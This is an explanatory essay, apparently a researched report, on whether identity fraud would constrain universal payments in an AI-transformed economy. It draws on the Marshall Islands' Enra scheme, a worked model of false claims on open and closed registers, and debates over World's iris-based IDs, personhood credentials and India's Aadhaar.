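# Does identity fraud limit redistribution in an economy transformed by AI?

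## How a payment reaches everyone, and where false claims enter

Identity fraud is the use of a stolen, invented or duplicated identity to obtain money or services. Tax offices and welfare agencies have long dealt with it, but artificial intelligence (AI) could make it matter more. If software takes over much of the work that people now do for pay, governments or companies may have to send money to whole populations in some way other than wages. AI also makes false documents, faces and voices cheaper to produce. Would false and repeated claims then limit which payment schemes can work and how generous they can be?

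As of December 2026, no country appears to have enacted a scheme designed for an automated economy. Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (30 November 2026) still described AI-linked universal payments as proposals. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discussed a Senate bill for an AI wealth fund that had not become law. It also reported no evidence, as of July, that AI had widely disrupted the labour market.

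Most of the proposals take one of three forms. A basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no duty to work, according to the Basic Income Earth Network definition quoted in Brown's *Why the Marshall Islands’ new basic income programme serves as a blueprint*. A citizen's dividend is a share of the returns on a publicly owned fund or resource. Alaska has paid its residents one from its oil fund since 1982, and Fortune (2026) puts the 2026 payment at $1,200. A compute share is a personal allotment of AI computing power that the holder can use, sell or give away. Quartz describes a version in which every citizen would receive AI tokens, the units AI companies use to measure how much people use their models.

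The closest working example of a national basic income is in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of some 42,000 people. In November 2025 it began paying about $200 a quarter to every citizen living there. The scheme, called Enra, has little to do with automation. Nematova and Ryu, in *Beyond Cash*, explain it against a background of emigration and high living costs. Enra is small and new, and the local press has followed its administration closely, so it is a good case for tracing a universal payment step by step.

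### From a list of names to money in hand

Somebody first has to list the people who are eligible. The Marshall Islands did this by open registration, and 33,119 citizens signed up before the first payment. The fraud at this step is the "ghost", an invented recipient whom an insider adds to the list to collect the money. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) studied subsidised grain in Jharkhand, India, where about 15 percent of listed beneficiaries received nothing in a given month. At most 3 percent of those were ghosts, and most were real people who could not collect.

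A crude test for ghosts is to compare the number of registrations with the population. A list longer than the population must contain at least one entry that should not be there. Enra had 41,355 registrations by May 2026, slightly fewer than the 42,418 people counted in the 2021 census. That is little evidence of whether any single entry is valid, and the comparison becomes less reliable every year because the population has been shrinking.

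The next step is identity proofing, which checks at enrolment that an applicant is the real person they say they are. Enra staff did this from documents. Hosia reported in *‘Enra’ program deluged with applicants* that nobody had to show a social security card, because staff could verify the number from a national identity card, driving licence or passport. Impersonation happens at this step, when someone presents a real person's details as their own. The victim may find out only when their own application fails. A fraudster can also create a synthetic identity by combining real and made-up details, such as a genuine number and an invented name, so nobody with that name exists to complain. Proofing also depends on how the applicant's documents were obtained, since someone who used a false birth certificate to get a genuine passport will pass.

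Deduplication, the check that nobody is enrolled twice, is separate from proofing. A woman can truthfully prove who she is at two offices, under her maiden name at one and her married name at the other, and collect twice. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many participants to collect many shares. Proofing checks one applicant at a time, but deduplication has to compare each applicant with everyone already on the list, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of people. A list of 40,610 names contains about 825 million pairs. A matching program that wrongly matched one in ten million of those pairs would produce about 80 false alarms, each involving two people who may both be entitled to payment.

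A false match can stop payments to someone who is entitled to them. In October 2026 the US government halted health insurance subsidies for about 189,000 people whom it had flagged as dead or as having duplicate government coverage. IBTimes UK's *RFK Jr Defends Cutting 189,000 Obamacare Subsidies* (2026) reported concern about safeguards and appeals. The duplicates were second policies rather than second identities, but a person whose records are wrong faces the same risk in either case.

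Most existing benefits then check conditions such as income, savings, work or disability. False claims at this step typically come from real people, enrolled once under their own names, who hide a wage or claim to have lost a job they still hold, which no identity check will catch. Enra requires only citizenship and residence, and residence has been the more difficult condition. According to the Marshall Islands Journal's *Enra payment delay*, administrators worried about citizens who had registered while visiting Majuro, the capital, and then returned home to another country.

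Once a person is on the list, authentication checks at each payment that the person collecting is the person who enrolled. In Jharkhand this meant a fingerprint scan at the ration shop. Elsewhere it may be a password, a card or a code sent to a phone. A thief who gets hold of it can take over a properly enrolled person's account and divert the money, even if every earlier check was correct. The risk also depends on how the money is paid. Enra pays by cheque, bank deposit or an optional mobile wallet. A thief has to physically obtain a cheque, but might empty a wallet from abroad.

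Insiders can take part of a payment. Muralidharan and colleagues found that beneficiaries in Jharkhand had signed with their fingerprints for more grain than they took home. The scanner had correctly identified them, but the dealer had kept some of the grain. Economists call spending that does not reach entitled recipients leakage, and this kind of leakage involves no false identity.

Last, someone has to remove people who have died or left from the list. A son can keep collecting his late mother's payment without forging any papers if he doesn't report her death. Official death records have gaps, so the U.S. Treasury offers federal paying agencies a commercial file drawn from probate courts, thousands of newspapers and more than 3,000 funeral homes. It can include deaths missing from the public version of the Social Security death file. The Manchester Times' *$186 billion in federal payment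 errors likely an undercount* reports that the Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act became law in February 2026.

The Marshall Islands checked its payment list against immigration records to find people who had left the country. *Enra payments were made at the ECC Gym on March 27* (Johnson, 2026) reports that anyone away for more than 90 days lost the payment unless they had a reason such as study, diplomatic service or medical treatment, and that officials expected to remove about 410 people before the May 2026 distribution. Enra divided a fixed sum of about $6.6 million a quarter equally among everyone registered, so when registrations rose from 33,119 to 40,610, each share fell from about $200 to $160. Late sign-ups by people who were already entitled probably account for most of that fall. At $160 each, 410 wrong entries cost only about $66,000 a quarter, or $1.60 for every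 other recipient. The immigration check would not catch an invented citizen, who would have no travel records and so would pass the 90-day test.

### Paying from a list and paying on application

How much each of these frauds matters depends heavily on who starts the process. For example, suppose a bookkeeper called Joan loses her clients to software.

Under a registry-based payment, the government sends money to people already on an official list, without an application. For example, it can pay Joan using her date of birth from the civil register and her bank account from last year's tax refund. Because there is no application, Joan can't lie on one and a stranger can't submit one in her name. A fraudster would have to change the record itself, by redirecting her payment to another account or bribing a clerk to add a fictitious person. Joan's main risk is that her record is wrong or missing.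 If she has closed the account, or was never on the list because she worked for cash, she gets nothing and may not know that she was due a payment.

Under a claims-based payment, Joan applies and states that she qualifies, giving her name and number, her former earnings and the date her work stopped. If the agency verifies everything before paying, she waits for weeks. If it pays at once and checks later, a stranger with her stolen details can collect before she does, Joan can inflate her old earnings, and a gang can send in the same form ten thousand times, because anyone can submit it. The emergency unemployment benefits that US states paid during the COVID-19 pandemic worked by application. *Unemployment Insurance*, a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates that fraud accounted for 11 to 15 percent of the total paid.

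A universal payment may require people to claim it, or the government may pay it automatically from a registry. Taiwan's 2025 cash payment was for everybody, but it had a claim period, which closed on 30 April 2026 (Prochazka 2026, *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*). Enra combines the two methods, since citizens register once and the government then pays from the list. Registries are also built from claims, such as a parent reporting a birth or a worker signing up for tax. Their advantage is that people made most of those claims years earlier and for other purposes, when no new payment gave them a reason to invent anyone.

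### Fraud, mistakes and the people who go unpaid

Official loss figures rarely measure identity fraud separately. An improper payment is one that should not have been made or was for the wrong amount, whatever the reason. Fraud is narrower because it requires wilful misrepresentation, as GAO (2026) explained in an interview with its staff. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports $186 billion in improper payments across 64 federal programmes in fiscal 2025. By GAO's count, about 82 percent of that was overpayment, which includes plain error. The total also leaves out some vulnerable programmes, so it does not set an upper or lower limit on fraud, let alone on fraud by false identity.

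*Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), uses finer categories. It sorts overpayments into fraud, claimant error (the claimant gave wrong information with no sign of intent) and official error (the government made the mistake). A suspicion of intent is enough for DWP to count an overpayment as fraud. But its headline rate excludes about £1,030 million that it overpaid in one disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, to people who could not reasonably have known that they should report a change in their condition. Synthetic identities are easier to classify because nobody creates one by accident, but a duplicate can arise without dishonesty on either side, as when a clerk opens a second file for a newly married woman.

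A wrong decision can pay someone who is not entitled (an error of inclusion) or fail to pay someone who is (an error of exclusion). Muralidharan and colleagues treat the choice between these errors as the core problem in setting identity requirements, since a stricter check tends to reduce errors of inclusion and increase errors of exclusion. A review of a registry can reveal both. When Sri Lanka re-certified its Aswesuma welfare registry in 2026, the authorities removed 331,653 people as unqualified and added 153,511 as newly eligible, according to Daily FT's *Aswesuma re-certification removes 331,653, adds 153,511* (2026). Some of those additions may reflect changed circumstances rather than earlier mistakes.

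Errors of exclusion are harder to count because DWP's reviewers sample only existing claims, which leaves out people who gave up at the identity check or never applied. DWP estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion and underpaid £1.2 billion in the financial year ending 2026, but the underpayment figure omits any money those people were entitled to.

### What a payment to everyone still has to ask

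A payment that goes to everybody doesn't require questions about income or work. Nematova and Ryu count lower administrative burdens and less exclusion among its advantages. British figures suggest that it might also avoid much of the fraud. Universal Credit, which tops up low incomes and supports people out of work, depends on circumstances that change from month to month. DWP estimates that 8.5 percent of spending on it was overpaid, 6.8 percent through fraud, and that over 60 percent of that fraud came from undeclared earnings, partners and savings. The State Pension depends mainly on age and on a contribution record that the government itself keeps. It cost nearly twice as much as Universal Credit (£146.1 billion against £79.2 billion), but only 0.2 percent was overpaid, and the estimate for fraud rounded to £0 million.

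The pension is an easy test, though. Its recipients are at least 66 and have decades of contribution records, which would be hard to fake for a newly invented person. A payment that also covered infants and recent arrivals would include many people with hardly any records. DWP's reviewers also do not examine pensioners with a reported overseas address, and they adjust the estimate for deaths abroad that are reported late.

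A universal payment still requires checking that each person on the list is real, alive and counted once. The first check fails when the list includes ghosts or synthetic identities, the second when a death goes unreported, and the third when someone is listed twice. A national scheme must also decide who belongs to the country, as Enra's visitors showed. Authentication and honest paymasters are still necessary, because a thief can steal the payment of a recipient who passes every check.

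Dropping the other questions also changes what a false identity is worth. Someone who invents a Universal Credit claimant also has to invent a rent, a household and a work history, and give consistent answers when the agency asks again. A false entry on a universal list requires none of this. It would bring in about $800 a year on the Enra list, or $12,000 a year in a scheme that paid $1,000 a month, until somebody removed it.

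## When fraud would be the binding constraint: a worked model

Every payment scheme loses some money to fraud, and most continue anyway. If a government sends $1,000 a year to everybody and finds that 1 percent of the money was claimed under fake identities, it will probably run the same scheme next year and try harder to detect them. Fraud is a binding constraint only when it changes which scheme is best, so that making false claims harder would allow a better one.

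The limit may be fiscal, meaning that false claimants take so much money that the government has to cut the payment, raise taxes or stop paying. Losses on that scale should appear in the public accounts.

Fraud may instead rule out certain designs. A government might safely pay people from a list it already holds, but not from applications that anybody with a phone can send in. Low measured fraud is therefore weak evidence that fraud does not limit redistribution, because officials may have avoided the designs that would have attracted it.

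Or the limit may be political. Voters can withdraw their support at a level of loss that the budget could easily carry.

### A pot of money and the price of a false claim

The model below is an original illustration. Its inputs, including the price of a false identity, are round numbers rather than estimates.

A government divides a fixed pot of B dollars a year equally among everyone on its list. The list holds N real people and F false claims, so each entry receives

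b = B / (N + F).

A false claim costs k dollars to make, including the stolen or invented details, the forged documents and the labour. It pays b dollars a year for T years, until somebody removes it. A fraudster profits whenever the total, bT, is greater than k.

Suppose that anyone can apply and that plenty of people are willing to cheat, a condition economists call free entry. Each new false claim splits the pot among more claimants, which slightly lowers the payment for everybody, fraudsters included. New false claims keep arriving until b falls to k/T, when they are no longer worth making.

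Suppose $350 billion a year is divided equally among 350 million real people. Without fraud, each gets $1,000 a year. Now suppose a false claim costs $200 to make and lasts half a year. At the full payment it would bring in $500, a profit of $300, so fraudsters keep adding claims until the annual payment falls to $200 / 0.5 = $400. The budget then supports 875 million claims, of which 525 million are false, and fraudsters collect 60 percent of the money. The fraudsters make no net profit, because keeping 525 million six-month claims on the list requires submitting 1.05 billion a year, at a cost of $210 billion, which equals the amount they collect.

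The payment, k/T, does not depend on the size of the pot. If the government doubles the pot to $700 billion, real people still get $400 each, and all of the extra $350 billion goes to another 875 million false claims. Fraud is the binding constraint here because only a higher k or a shorter T can raise the payment. If officials found false claims in three months instead of six, the payment would rise to $800. If a false claim cost more than $500, nobody would make one.

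No real agency would keep paying 875 million entries in a country of 350 million people. The crude comparison of the list with the census would expose the problem long before that, and the government would add checks, close applications or abandon the scheme. The 60 percent is therefore better read as a sign that the design could not survive in this form than as a forecast of treasury losses.

### Why a larger payment needs a stronger check

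To keep every fraudster out, k has to be at least as large as the full payment multiplied by T. If the payment is $1,000 a year and a false claim lasts six months, k must be at least $500. At $1,000 a month, the minimum rises to $6,000, or to $60,000 if false claims typically last five years. Raising the payment doesn't make a false identity harder to produce, so a check that is good enough for a small dividend may be useless for an income that people can live on.

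Economists have long argued that the risk of impostors limits how generous transfers can be. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, imagine two people, one of whom can earn twice as much as the other for the same effort. The government wants to tax the high earner and pay the low earner, but it can observe only their incomes, so the high earner could work less and pose as poor. The transfer must be small enough that posing isn't worthwhile, which in their numerical example means at most 1.25 units. The recipient would then choose to earn 4.375. If the government caps the recipient's earnings at 3.6, posing becomes less attractive and the transfer can rise to 1.575, which leaves the low earner better off despite the cap.

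Nichols and Zeckhauser extend the argument to "ordeals", requirements for qualifying that burden applicants without directly benefiting anyone. Eyal and Herlitz give waiting times, travel and form-filling as examples. If a transfer is worth 100 to one applicant and 10 to another, an ordeal with a burden equivalent to 11 for each will deter only the second. Such restrictions work only if they burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients.

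Identity fraud doesn't fit this theory neatly. The impostor in the 1982 theory is a real person who needs the transfer less than a poor person does, whereas someone running invented identities wants cash as much as most people and can have software fill in the forms. An ordeal can still separate fraudsters from real recipients if false claims are short-lived. Suppose everyone in the worked example had to visit an office to enrol, at a cost of $300 in time and travel. The cost of a false claim would rise from $200 to $500, just enough to remove the profit, unless fraudsters could hire people to make the visit for less. Real recipients would bear the same $300, but only once, for a payment they might collect for decades. Across 350 million people, that comes to $105 billion, half of what fraudsters would otherwise have taken in a single year.

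### Closing the register

The government can also limit the number of false entries directly, by using a closed register. An open register accepts anyone who applies while the scheme is running. A closed register, used for registry-based payments, includes only people who were already on an official list or whom another office adds for other purposes. It may contain false entries from the start, but new applications cannot add more.

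Suppose a closed register contains 10 million false entries that somebody can exploit. All of them will be used, because each brings in far more than $200. But the pot is divided among 360 million entries, so the payment is about $972, a loss of 2.8 percent. Doubling the pot doubles what real people receive.

| Register | Pot | Cost of a false claim | Time until removal | Yearly payment | False claims | Share lost |
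|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | $350bn | $200 | 6 months | $400 | 525m | 60% |
| Open | $350bn | $200 | 3 months | $800 | 87.5m | 20% |
| Open | $700bn | $200 | 6 months | $400 | 1,400m | 80% |
| Open | $350bn | over $500 | 6 months | $1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Closed | $350bn | $200 | 6 months | $972 | 10m | 2.8% |
| Closed | $700bn | $200 | 6 months | $1,944 | 10m | 2.8% |

A loss of 2 or 3 percent is at least plausible for a list of this kind. In Jharkhand, about 70 percent of ration cards came from a census rather than from applications. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that ghosts made up at most 3 percent of households there. They confirmed that 1.5 percent of sampled households did not exist and could not settle the status of another 1.5 percent. But that estimate covers one list in one state, and a list with no previous cash value could be cleaner or less well kept.

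A closed register resembles the tags in *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (Akerlof, 1978), which are characteristics, such as age or employment status, that identify groups who are needy on average. Because the money goes to fewer people, a government can pay them relatively generously while keeping marginal tax rates relatively low. An entry on last year's tax roll identifies real people rather than needy ones, but it is useful here because nobody can acquire one after hearing about the payment.

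*Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits* (Kleven and Kopczuk, 2008) points out that in Akerlof's model the government may miss some needy people but never tags anyone by mistake. Tagging is much less appealing if people can fake the tags. Suppose the $350 billion goes only to the 70 million people in greatest need, who should get $5,000 each. If a false claim to be one of them still costs $200 and lasts six months, fraudsters will keep entering until the payment falls back to $400, and they will take 92 percent of the pot. To prevent this, a false claim would have to cost $2,500, compared with $500 when everybody is paid, because dividing the same pot among everybody makes each false identity worth less.

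### When the government promises an amount

A fixed pot discourages fraud because every false claim reduces the value of the next. Enra, the Marshall Islands scheme, works this way. Many other benefits lack this check because the government promises a set amount to each person who qualifies and finds the money for however many people claim.

Under a guarantee of $1,000, each false claim yields a profit of $300 no matter how many have already been made, so nothing in the model stops fraudsters from making more. At 525 million false claims, the bill would be $875 billion instead of $350 billion. The growth would end only when fraudsters ran out of usable identities, officials got faster at detecting fraud, or the treasury stopped paying, none of which the model includes.

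With a closed register, the difference nearly disappears. Ten million false entries would cost a guarantee scheme $10 billion, putting it 2.9 percent over budget. Taxpayers would bear that loss, whereas under a fixed pot the other recipients would bear it.

### What a wrongly refused dollar is worth

Stricter checks and closed registers also turn away people who are entitled. Imagine a check that cuts leakage by 2 percent of spending but wrongly refuses 1 percent of benefits. On $350 billion, it keeps $7 billion from fraudsters and $3.5 billion from real people. Whether that is a good bargain depends on an exclusion weight, w, the number of leaked dollars that do as much harm as one dollar wrongly refused. The check is worth having only if w is less than 2. Its own running cost lowers the bar, so if the check costs 0.5 percent of spending, w has to be less than 1.5. In general,

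w < (leakage prevented − cost of the check) / benefits wrongly refused.

A refused dollar stays in the pot, where it benefits other recipients or taxpayers, and w measures the harm after allowing for that benefit. Missing a $1,000 dividend is an annoyance for someone with a salary, but missing a payment could mean eviction for someone who has lost their wages and lives on the scheme. So w probably rises with the scheme's generosity. This is a problem because generous schemes also need the strictest checks.

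The break-even point varied widely in Jharkhand. In July 2017 the state began to adjust grain deliveries according to the shops' electronic records. Where the scanners were newest, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the value of grain delivered fell by 92 rupees per ration card in the first month. About 72 of those rupees had been leaking and 20 had been reaching beneficiaries, so the reform was worthwhile for any w below about 3.6, ignoring its cost. Where shops had used scanners for longer, the first-month reduction was 121 rupees of leakage and 62 rupees of benefits, so the break-even point was near 2. Over four months in those areas, the split between leakage and benefits was 51 to 49, and the break-even point was barely above 1. Most of this leakage probably involved dealers rather than false identities.

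The state also deleted about 144,000 ration cards between October 2016 and May 2018, and 88 percent of them belonged to households that existed. If all those households were still entitled, which the study does not establish, about seven lost a card for every ghost removed. Deletion would then make sense only if w were below 0.14.

### Screening for need and counting people

The 2008 paper by Kleven and Kopczuk adds people who never apply. In their model, the government chooses how rigorously to test applicants. A more rigorous test measures need more accurately but requires more time and paperwork, so some eligible people don't apply. Someone who is indifferent to risk applies when the benefit multiplied by the chance of receiving it is worth more than the time and effort of applying. The fraudster makes much the same calculation. Kleven and Kopczuk count three kinds of error: eligible people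 who don't apply, eligible applicants whom the agency rejects, and ineligible applicants whom it pays.

Kleven and Kopczuk show that a government can always deter every ineligible applicant by making the test demanding enough. The best programme usually has a less demanding test and allows some of all three errors, because a test that strict would keep too many eligible people from getting benefits. The abstract of the published version (Kleven and Kopczuk 2011) describes complexity as a by-product of screening. On this view, a tedious form need not be a sign of bad administration. But agencies can still get the balance badly wrong. The 2008 paper cites a study of US disability insurance that estimated an award error rate of about 20 percent and a rejection error rate of about 60 percent.

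In the model, once the budget can cover the target minimum for everyone, the government pays everyone and needs no means test. That is a good argument for a basic income, but it depends on the government being able to count people. On the open register above, no budget is large enough to give everyone $1,000, because the payment stays at $400 however much the government adds. A large budget can remove the need to check whether Joan, the bookkeeper, is poor, but the government still has to check identities.

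### The weight that voters use

Surveys of the public give very different values for w. Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 2,200 Americans by the Better Government Lab, a research group at Georgetown and the University of Michigan. On average, respondents would accept about 192 ineligible recipients to prevent 1,000 eligible people from going without. If benefits are equal in size, that implies a w of roughly 0.19, low enough to justify very strict checks. Yet respondents opposed reducing documentation requirements by only 1,021 to 941, and those in favour were more often willing to pay extra tax for their choice.

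By contrast, experiments with 26,500 participants in *Second-Best Fairness* (Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2023) found that most people in the United States and Norway mind false negatives more than false positives, which suggests a w above 1. In the main experiment, participants decided whether to pay a worker who had claimed compensation meant only for people who had not been offered work (Folkestad, 2023, *FAIR paper published in American Economic Review*). Judging one worker's claim may bring out more sympathy than weighing errors that affect thousands of strangers in a survey. Most participants were also strongly averse to one error or the other, so an average w may describe few voters.

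The weight may also change after a scheme starts. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, asked people whether they would rather help ten deserving people who would miss a reward or stop ten undeserving people who would get one. The share who chose to help the deserving people was 54 percent when the policy was still being designed and 82 percent when the mistakes had already happened. In a second experiment with more realistic cases, such as tax credits for saving water, the share rose from 43 to 86 percent. A legislature could therefore adopt strict checks with public approval and face public anger about the results a year later.

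Americans are split by party over whether preventing fraud should come before access. *The Fraud Prevention vs. Access Debate* (Change Research, 2026) reports a January 2026 poll of 1,348 registered voters in which nine in ten Republicans put preventing fraud first, even if that reduced access, compared with 19 percent of Democrats. Voters who had heard a lot about welfare fraud in Minnesota also largely favoured prevention, although they may have followed the story because they already cared about fraud.

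If fraud reduces support for a scheme, the pot shrinks. The 2021 version of Haaland and Olden's *Fraud Concerns and Support for Economic Relief Programs* (2022) found that information about fewer audits reduces support for economic relief programs. In the closed-register example, false entries cost each real person $28 a year. If a scandal over those entries led the legislature to cut the pot by a tenth, each person would lose another $97, more than three times the loss from the false entries.

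Universal payments may be partly protected from this. *Does more for the poor mean less for the poor?* extends Akerlof's model by letting voters set the tax rate, and finds that the gains from targeting may not make up for the money voters withdraw. A flat grant to everyone, paid for by a proportional tax, keeps their support. The paper deals with who receives the money, not fraud, so it is an open question how voters would treat a universal grant that had visibly paid ghosts.

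### What the model leaves out

The model holds k, the cost of a false claim, constant. But k would rise well before fraudsters had made 525 million false claims, because the cheapest stolen identities would run out first. AI may lower k. The threat of prison adds to k mainly for fraudsters within reach of the police. T should fall as claims multiply, because ten thousand applications from one address are easier to spot than ten.

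The 10 million on the closed register isn't really fixed either. A clerk who wouldn't risk his job to sell an entry worth $500 might do it for one worth $6,000, so raising payments could corrupt the register.

The model counts only losses from extra entries, which fall evenly on everyone. A thief who takes over a real person's account changes neither F nor b, but the victim loses the whole payment. The model also assumes that all 350 million real people claim their share, even when it has dropped to $400, and that funding the pot doesn't change how much anyone works or pays in tax.

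## The view that identity must be secured before money is shared

In the model, cheap false claims on an open register ruined the payment, and increasing the fund didn't help. Some technologists and officials think real schemes face much the same problem, and that a society must count people reliably before it can share money among them. Most of them argue for only part of this view. The developers of World, an identity project, connect identity checks to a global basic income. A group of researchers argues that AI is breaking older ways of recognising a person online, and government auditors want agencies to check claims before they pay.

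### World and the rule of one share each

World, formerly Worldcoin, gives people a digital identity after a device called the Orb scans their irises. According to Worldcoin's *Governance*, a chapter of the project's white paper, Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Max Novendstern came up with the idea and developed it through their company, Tools for Humanity. Altman also runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

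The founders required an identity check because they wanted to hand out money. They imagined a worldwide network for distributing a basic income, according to a feature republished by StatNano (2022), and Altman told Wired in 2021 that the coin might one day spread the profits of advanced AI. To share the coins evenly, they had to make sure each person registered only once. They didn't want to rely on government IDs because of the privacy risks, and they decided that only iris scans could work for billions of people.

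Worldcoin promises every human a share of its currency "simply for being human", where the law allows. The tokens provide an income only if someone will buy them. The white paper is cautious about that income, expressing only a hope of showing "a potential path to AI-funded UBI" (universal basic income).

World's developers are more definite about identity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) that proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to one unique human, ideally without revealing which one. The white paper cites his essay and calls proof of personhood an unsolved problem at global scale, which makes it hard to "distribute value on a large scale". Worldcoin's *Solving PoP at Scale* comes close to calling duplicates a binding constraint, arguing that many of them would "severely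 restrict the design space of possible applications". It includes welfare and UBI among the uses that would suffer.

For a global scheme, the developers care more about deduplication (checking that nobody enrols twice) than proofing (checking that people are who they say they are). Someone who enrols once under a false name doesn't reduce anyone else's share of an equal payment.

The case for iris scans rests on ruling out the alternatives. One person can open many email accounts and pass any number of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. According to the white paper, more than half the world's people lack an ID that can be verified digitally, and matching one country's documents with another's is highly error-prone. Systems in which members vouch for each other depend on fallible people, and AI may soon be able to build convincing networks of fake friends. The remaining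 option is biometrics. With billions enrolled, face recognition would wrongly reject more than a tenth of legitimate newcomers, whereas the developers put the false match rate for irises as low as one in 40 trillion comparisons. At that rate, if 8 billion people had already enrolled, about one newcomer in 5,000 would be wrongly flagged as a duplicate. The number of people who could enrol twice depends on the opposite error, failing to recognise an iris already on the list.

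Much of this reasoning depends on the scheme being global. A government that pays only its own residents can use the records it already has and rarely needs to interpret foreign documents. Even if World is right about a worldwide basic income, a national one might not need iris scans.

The argument also has a lot of money behind it. When Fortune (2023) described Tools for Humanity, the for-profit company had raised hundreds of millions in venture funding and Altman was its chair, although a nonprofit foundation acts as steward of the project. Pantera's *World*, an investment firm's case for the project, presents government services as a promising market because they make up 25 percent of US GDP. The nearer-term uses it lists are gaming, dating and social networking. Altman leads one company whose products make people harder to distinguish from software, and he co-founded another that offers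 a way to distinguish them. Critics have noticed, and the full title of Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* calls the project "a solution in search of its problem". The project's developers may still be right, but they have a financial stake in whether existing IDs are judged good enough.

### AI and the older ways of recognising a person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) make a broader argument in *Personhood credentials*. They expect AI to help deceivers by imitating people more convincingly, through text, faces, voices and ordinary-looking behaviour on websites, and by letting one person run many such imitations cheaply. In March 2026, Biometric Update described AI agents as "increasingly indistinguishable from real people".

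The paper describes a weakness in each of the usual defences. AI can solve CAPTCHAs and produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, which defeats a common remote check. Fees keep out poor users but do little to deter a fraudster with a profitable scheme. Phone numbers are too easy to collect. Adler and colleagues think two barriers remain, because software can't convincingly pass for a person offline or break the best cryptography.

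A personhood credential combines these barriers. Suppose Joan wants to claim a dividend. She first goes to an issuer, which checks her passport and records that somebody has used that passport number to enrol. Her phone creates a pair of linked codes, one secret and one public, and the issuer adds the public one to its list. When Joan claims, her phone proves to the payment office that she holds a secret code matching an entry on the list, without revealing which one. The phone also sends a number calculated from her credential and the name of the office. If she claims again, the number will be the same and the office can refuse her. Another office would receive a different number, so the two can't combine their records to track her.

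The office has now counted Joan once, but it doesn't know who she is. It can't tell whether she is a citizen unless she shows a second credential that proves it. If the issuer keeps no link between names and credentials, the office can't use a death certificate to stop her payments, so somebody with her phone could collect them after she died until the credential expired.

Adler and colleagues address benefits in only one sentence and a footnote. They write that AI-generated requests for government benefits or aid can drain resources even when the agency rejects them, and that screening applicants with a personhood credential may help. This harm differs from the one in the model. An office that can read 1,000 applications a day might normally receive 1,000. If bots send another 9,000 and staff catch every one, the office loses no money to fraud, but real applicants still wait because nine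 in ten of the forms that staff open are false. In the footnote, they warn that the extra screening could itself keep legitimate recipients from getting aid. They do not discuss basic income, and the closest they come to a compute share is mentioning credits for computing costs among the things that communities try to give each person only once.

Others have also linked basic income to proof of personhood. *Proof-of-Personhood*, an earlier academic paper, proposed a cryptocurrency whose even distribution might support "an experimental basic income infrastructure". *RUBI Explanation*, a proposal circulated on a web standards mailing list, would have each country issue personhood credentials as proof of eligibility for a basic income.

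Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, because a single issuer would have too much power. This arrangement would suit such a payment badly. Someone with three accounts may do little harm on a website. But if a payment office accepted credentials from three issuers for a $1,000 dividend, and 5 percent of people claimed with all three, the same money would have to cover 10 percent more shares. Honest people would get $909 and the others $2,727. Adler and colleagues suggest that issuers could check privately whether an applicant has already used the same ID card with another issuer, or could serve areas that don't overlap. A payment office would need one of those fixes or a single issuer.

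This paper also has commercial connections. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and a16z crypto, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backed World. They thank a Tools for Humanity employee for his contributions, and OpenAI had hosted Blania at its forum in 2023 to talk about proof of personhood. The authors say they do not endorse World ID or any other system, and many of them work at universities or nonprofits. One such author, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, thinks the Internet will inevitably need some proof of humanity soon, according to TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*.

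### The government version

Defenders of national biometric ID made a similar case before generative AI was a concern. Their main example is Aadhaar, India's system of unique numbers linked to fingerprints and iris scans. Nandan Nilekani, the first chairman of the agency that runs it, told a World Bank panel that a unique number eliminates "fakes and duplicates" from lists of beneficiaries and employees, and that this alone had saved the government $9 billion, Biometric Update reported. Amitabh Kant, the head of a government policy institute, later put the savings at 2.22 trillion rupees, or about $29 billion, across 315 federal and 500 state schemes, according to Biometric Update's *Indian government official claims $29B in savings from Aadhaar*.

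Both figures come from officials with a stake in Aadhaar's success, and Biometric Update got them from other news outlets. They should not be read as measurements of identity fraud. Multiplying deleted entries by the value of the benefit would count benefits lost by real households as savings, and most of the ration cards deleted in Jharkhand belonged to real households.

Cooking gas is a more useful example because identification seems to have changed the kind of scheme India could run. For years the government held down the price of gas for all buyers, which required no list of recipients. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2014) argues that states use product subsidies like this when they can't clearly identify the poor, and so waste money by subsidizing everyone. India then began selling gas at full price and compensating individual buyers directly, using biometric ID to detect duplicates.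 Center for Global Development's *Ghostbusters* (2015) projected savings of nearly $1 billion a year if the whole country adopted the method. That was a forecast, and not all of the savings could be attributed to identification, because the reform also changed the method of payment.

The Carnegie article accepts that a biometric database could be dangerous under an authoritarian government, but calls its use for transfers "unencumbered by controversy". That use has since proved controversial. *Putting Profit Before Welfare*, from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, reports the argument that the poor served as a "marketing strategy" for Aadhaar while private profit was the "real agenda".

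Governments have continued to tighten checks anyway. Biometric Update's *Govts tackle ID verification concerns for social benefits amid fraud threats* describes stricter identity rules in Brazil, India, South Africa and the Philippines, and an inquiry that found weaknesses in a South African relief grant. Officials there expect the changes to reduce fraud and make access easier for elderly and infirm people.

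The US Government Accountability Office has long urged agencies to prevent false payments instead of paying first and trying to recover the money later ("pay and chase"). Agencies can do this without biometrics by checking claims against tax and prison records or the Treasury's file of deaths before sending any money. The office is mostly concerned with existing programmes and does not claim that a universal income must wait for a new identity system.

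### From bigger payments to earlier checks

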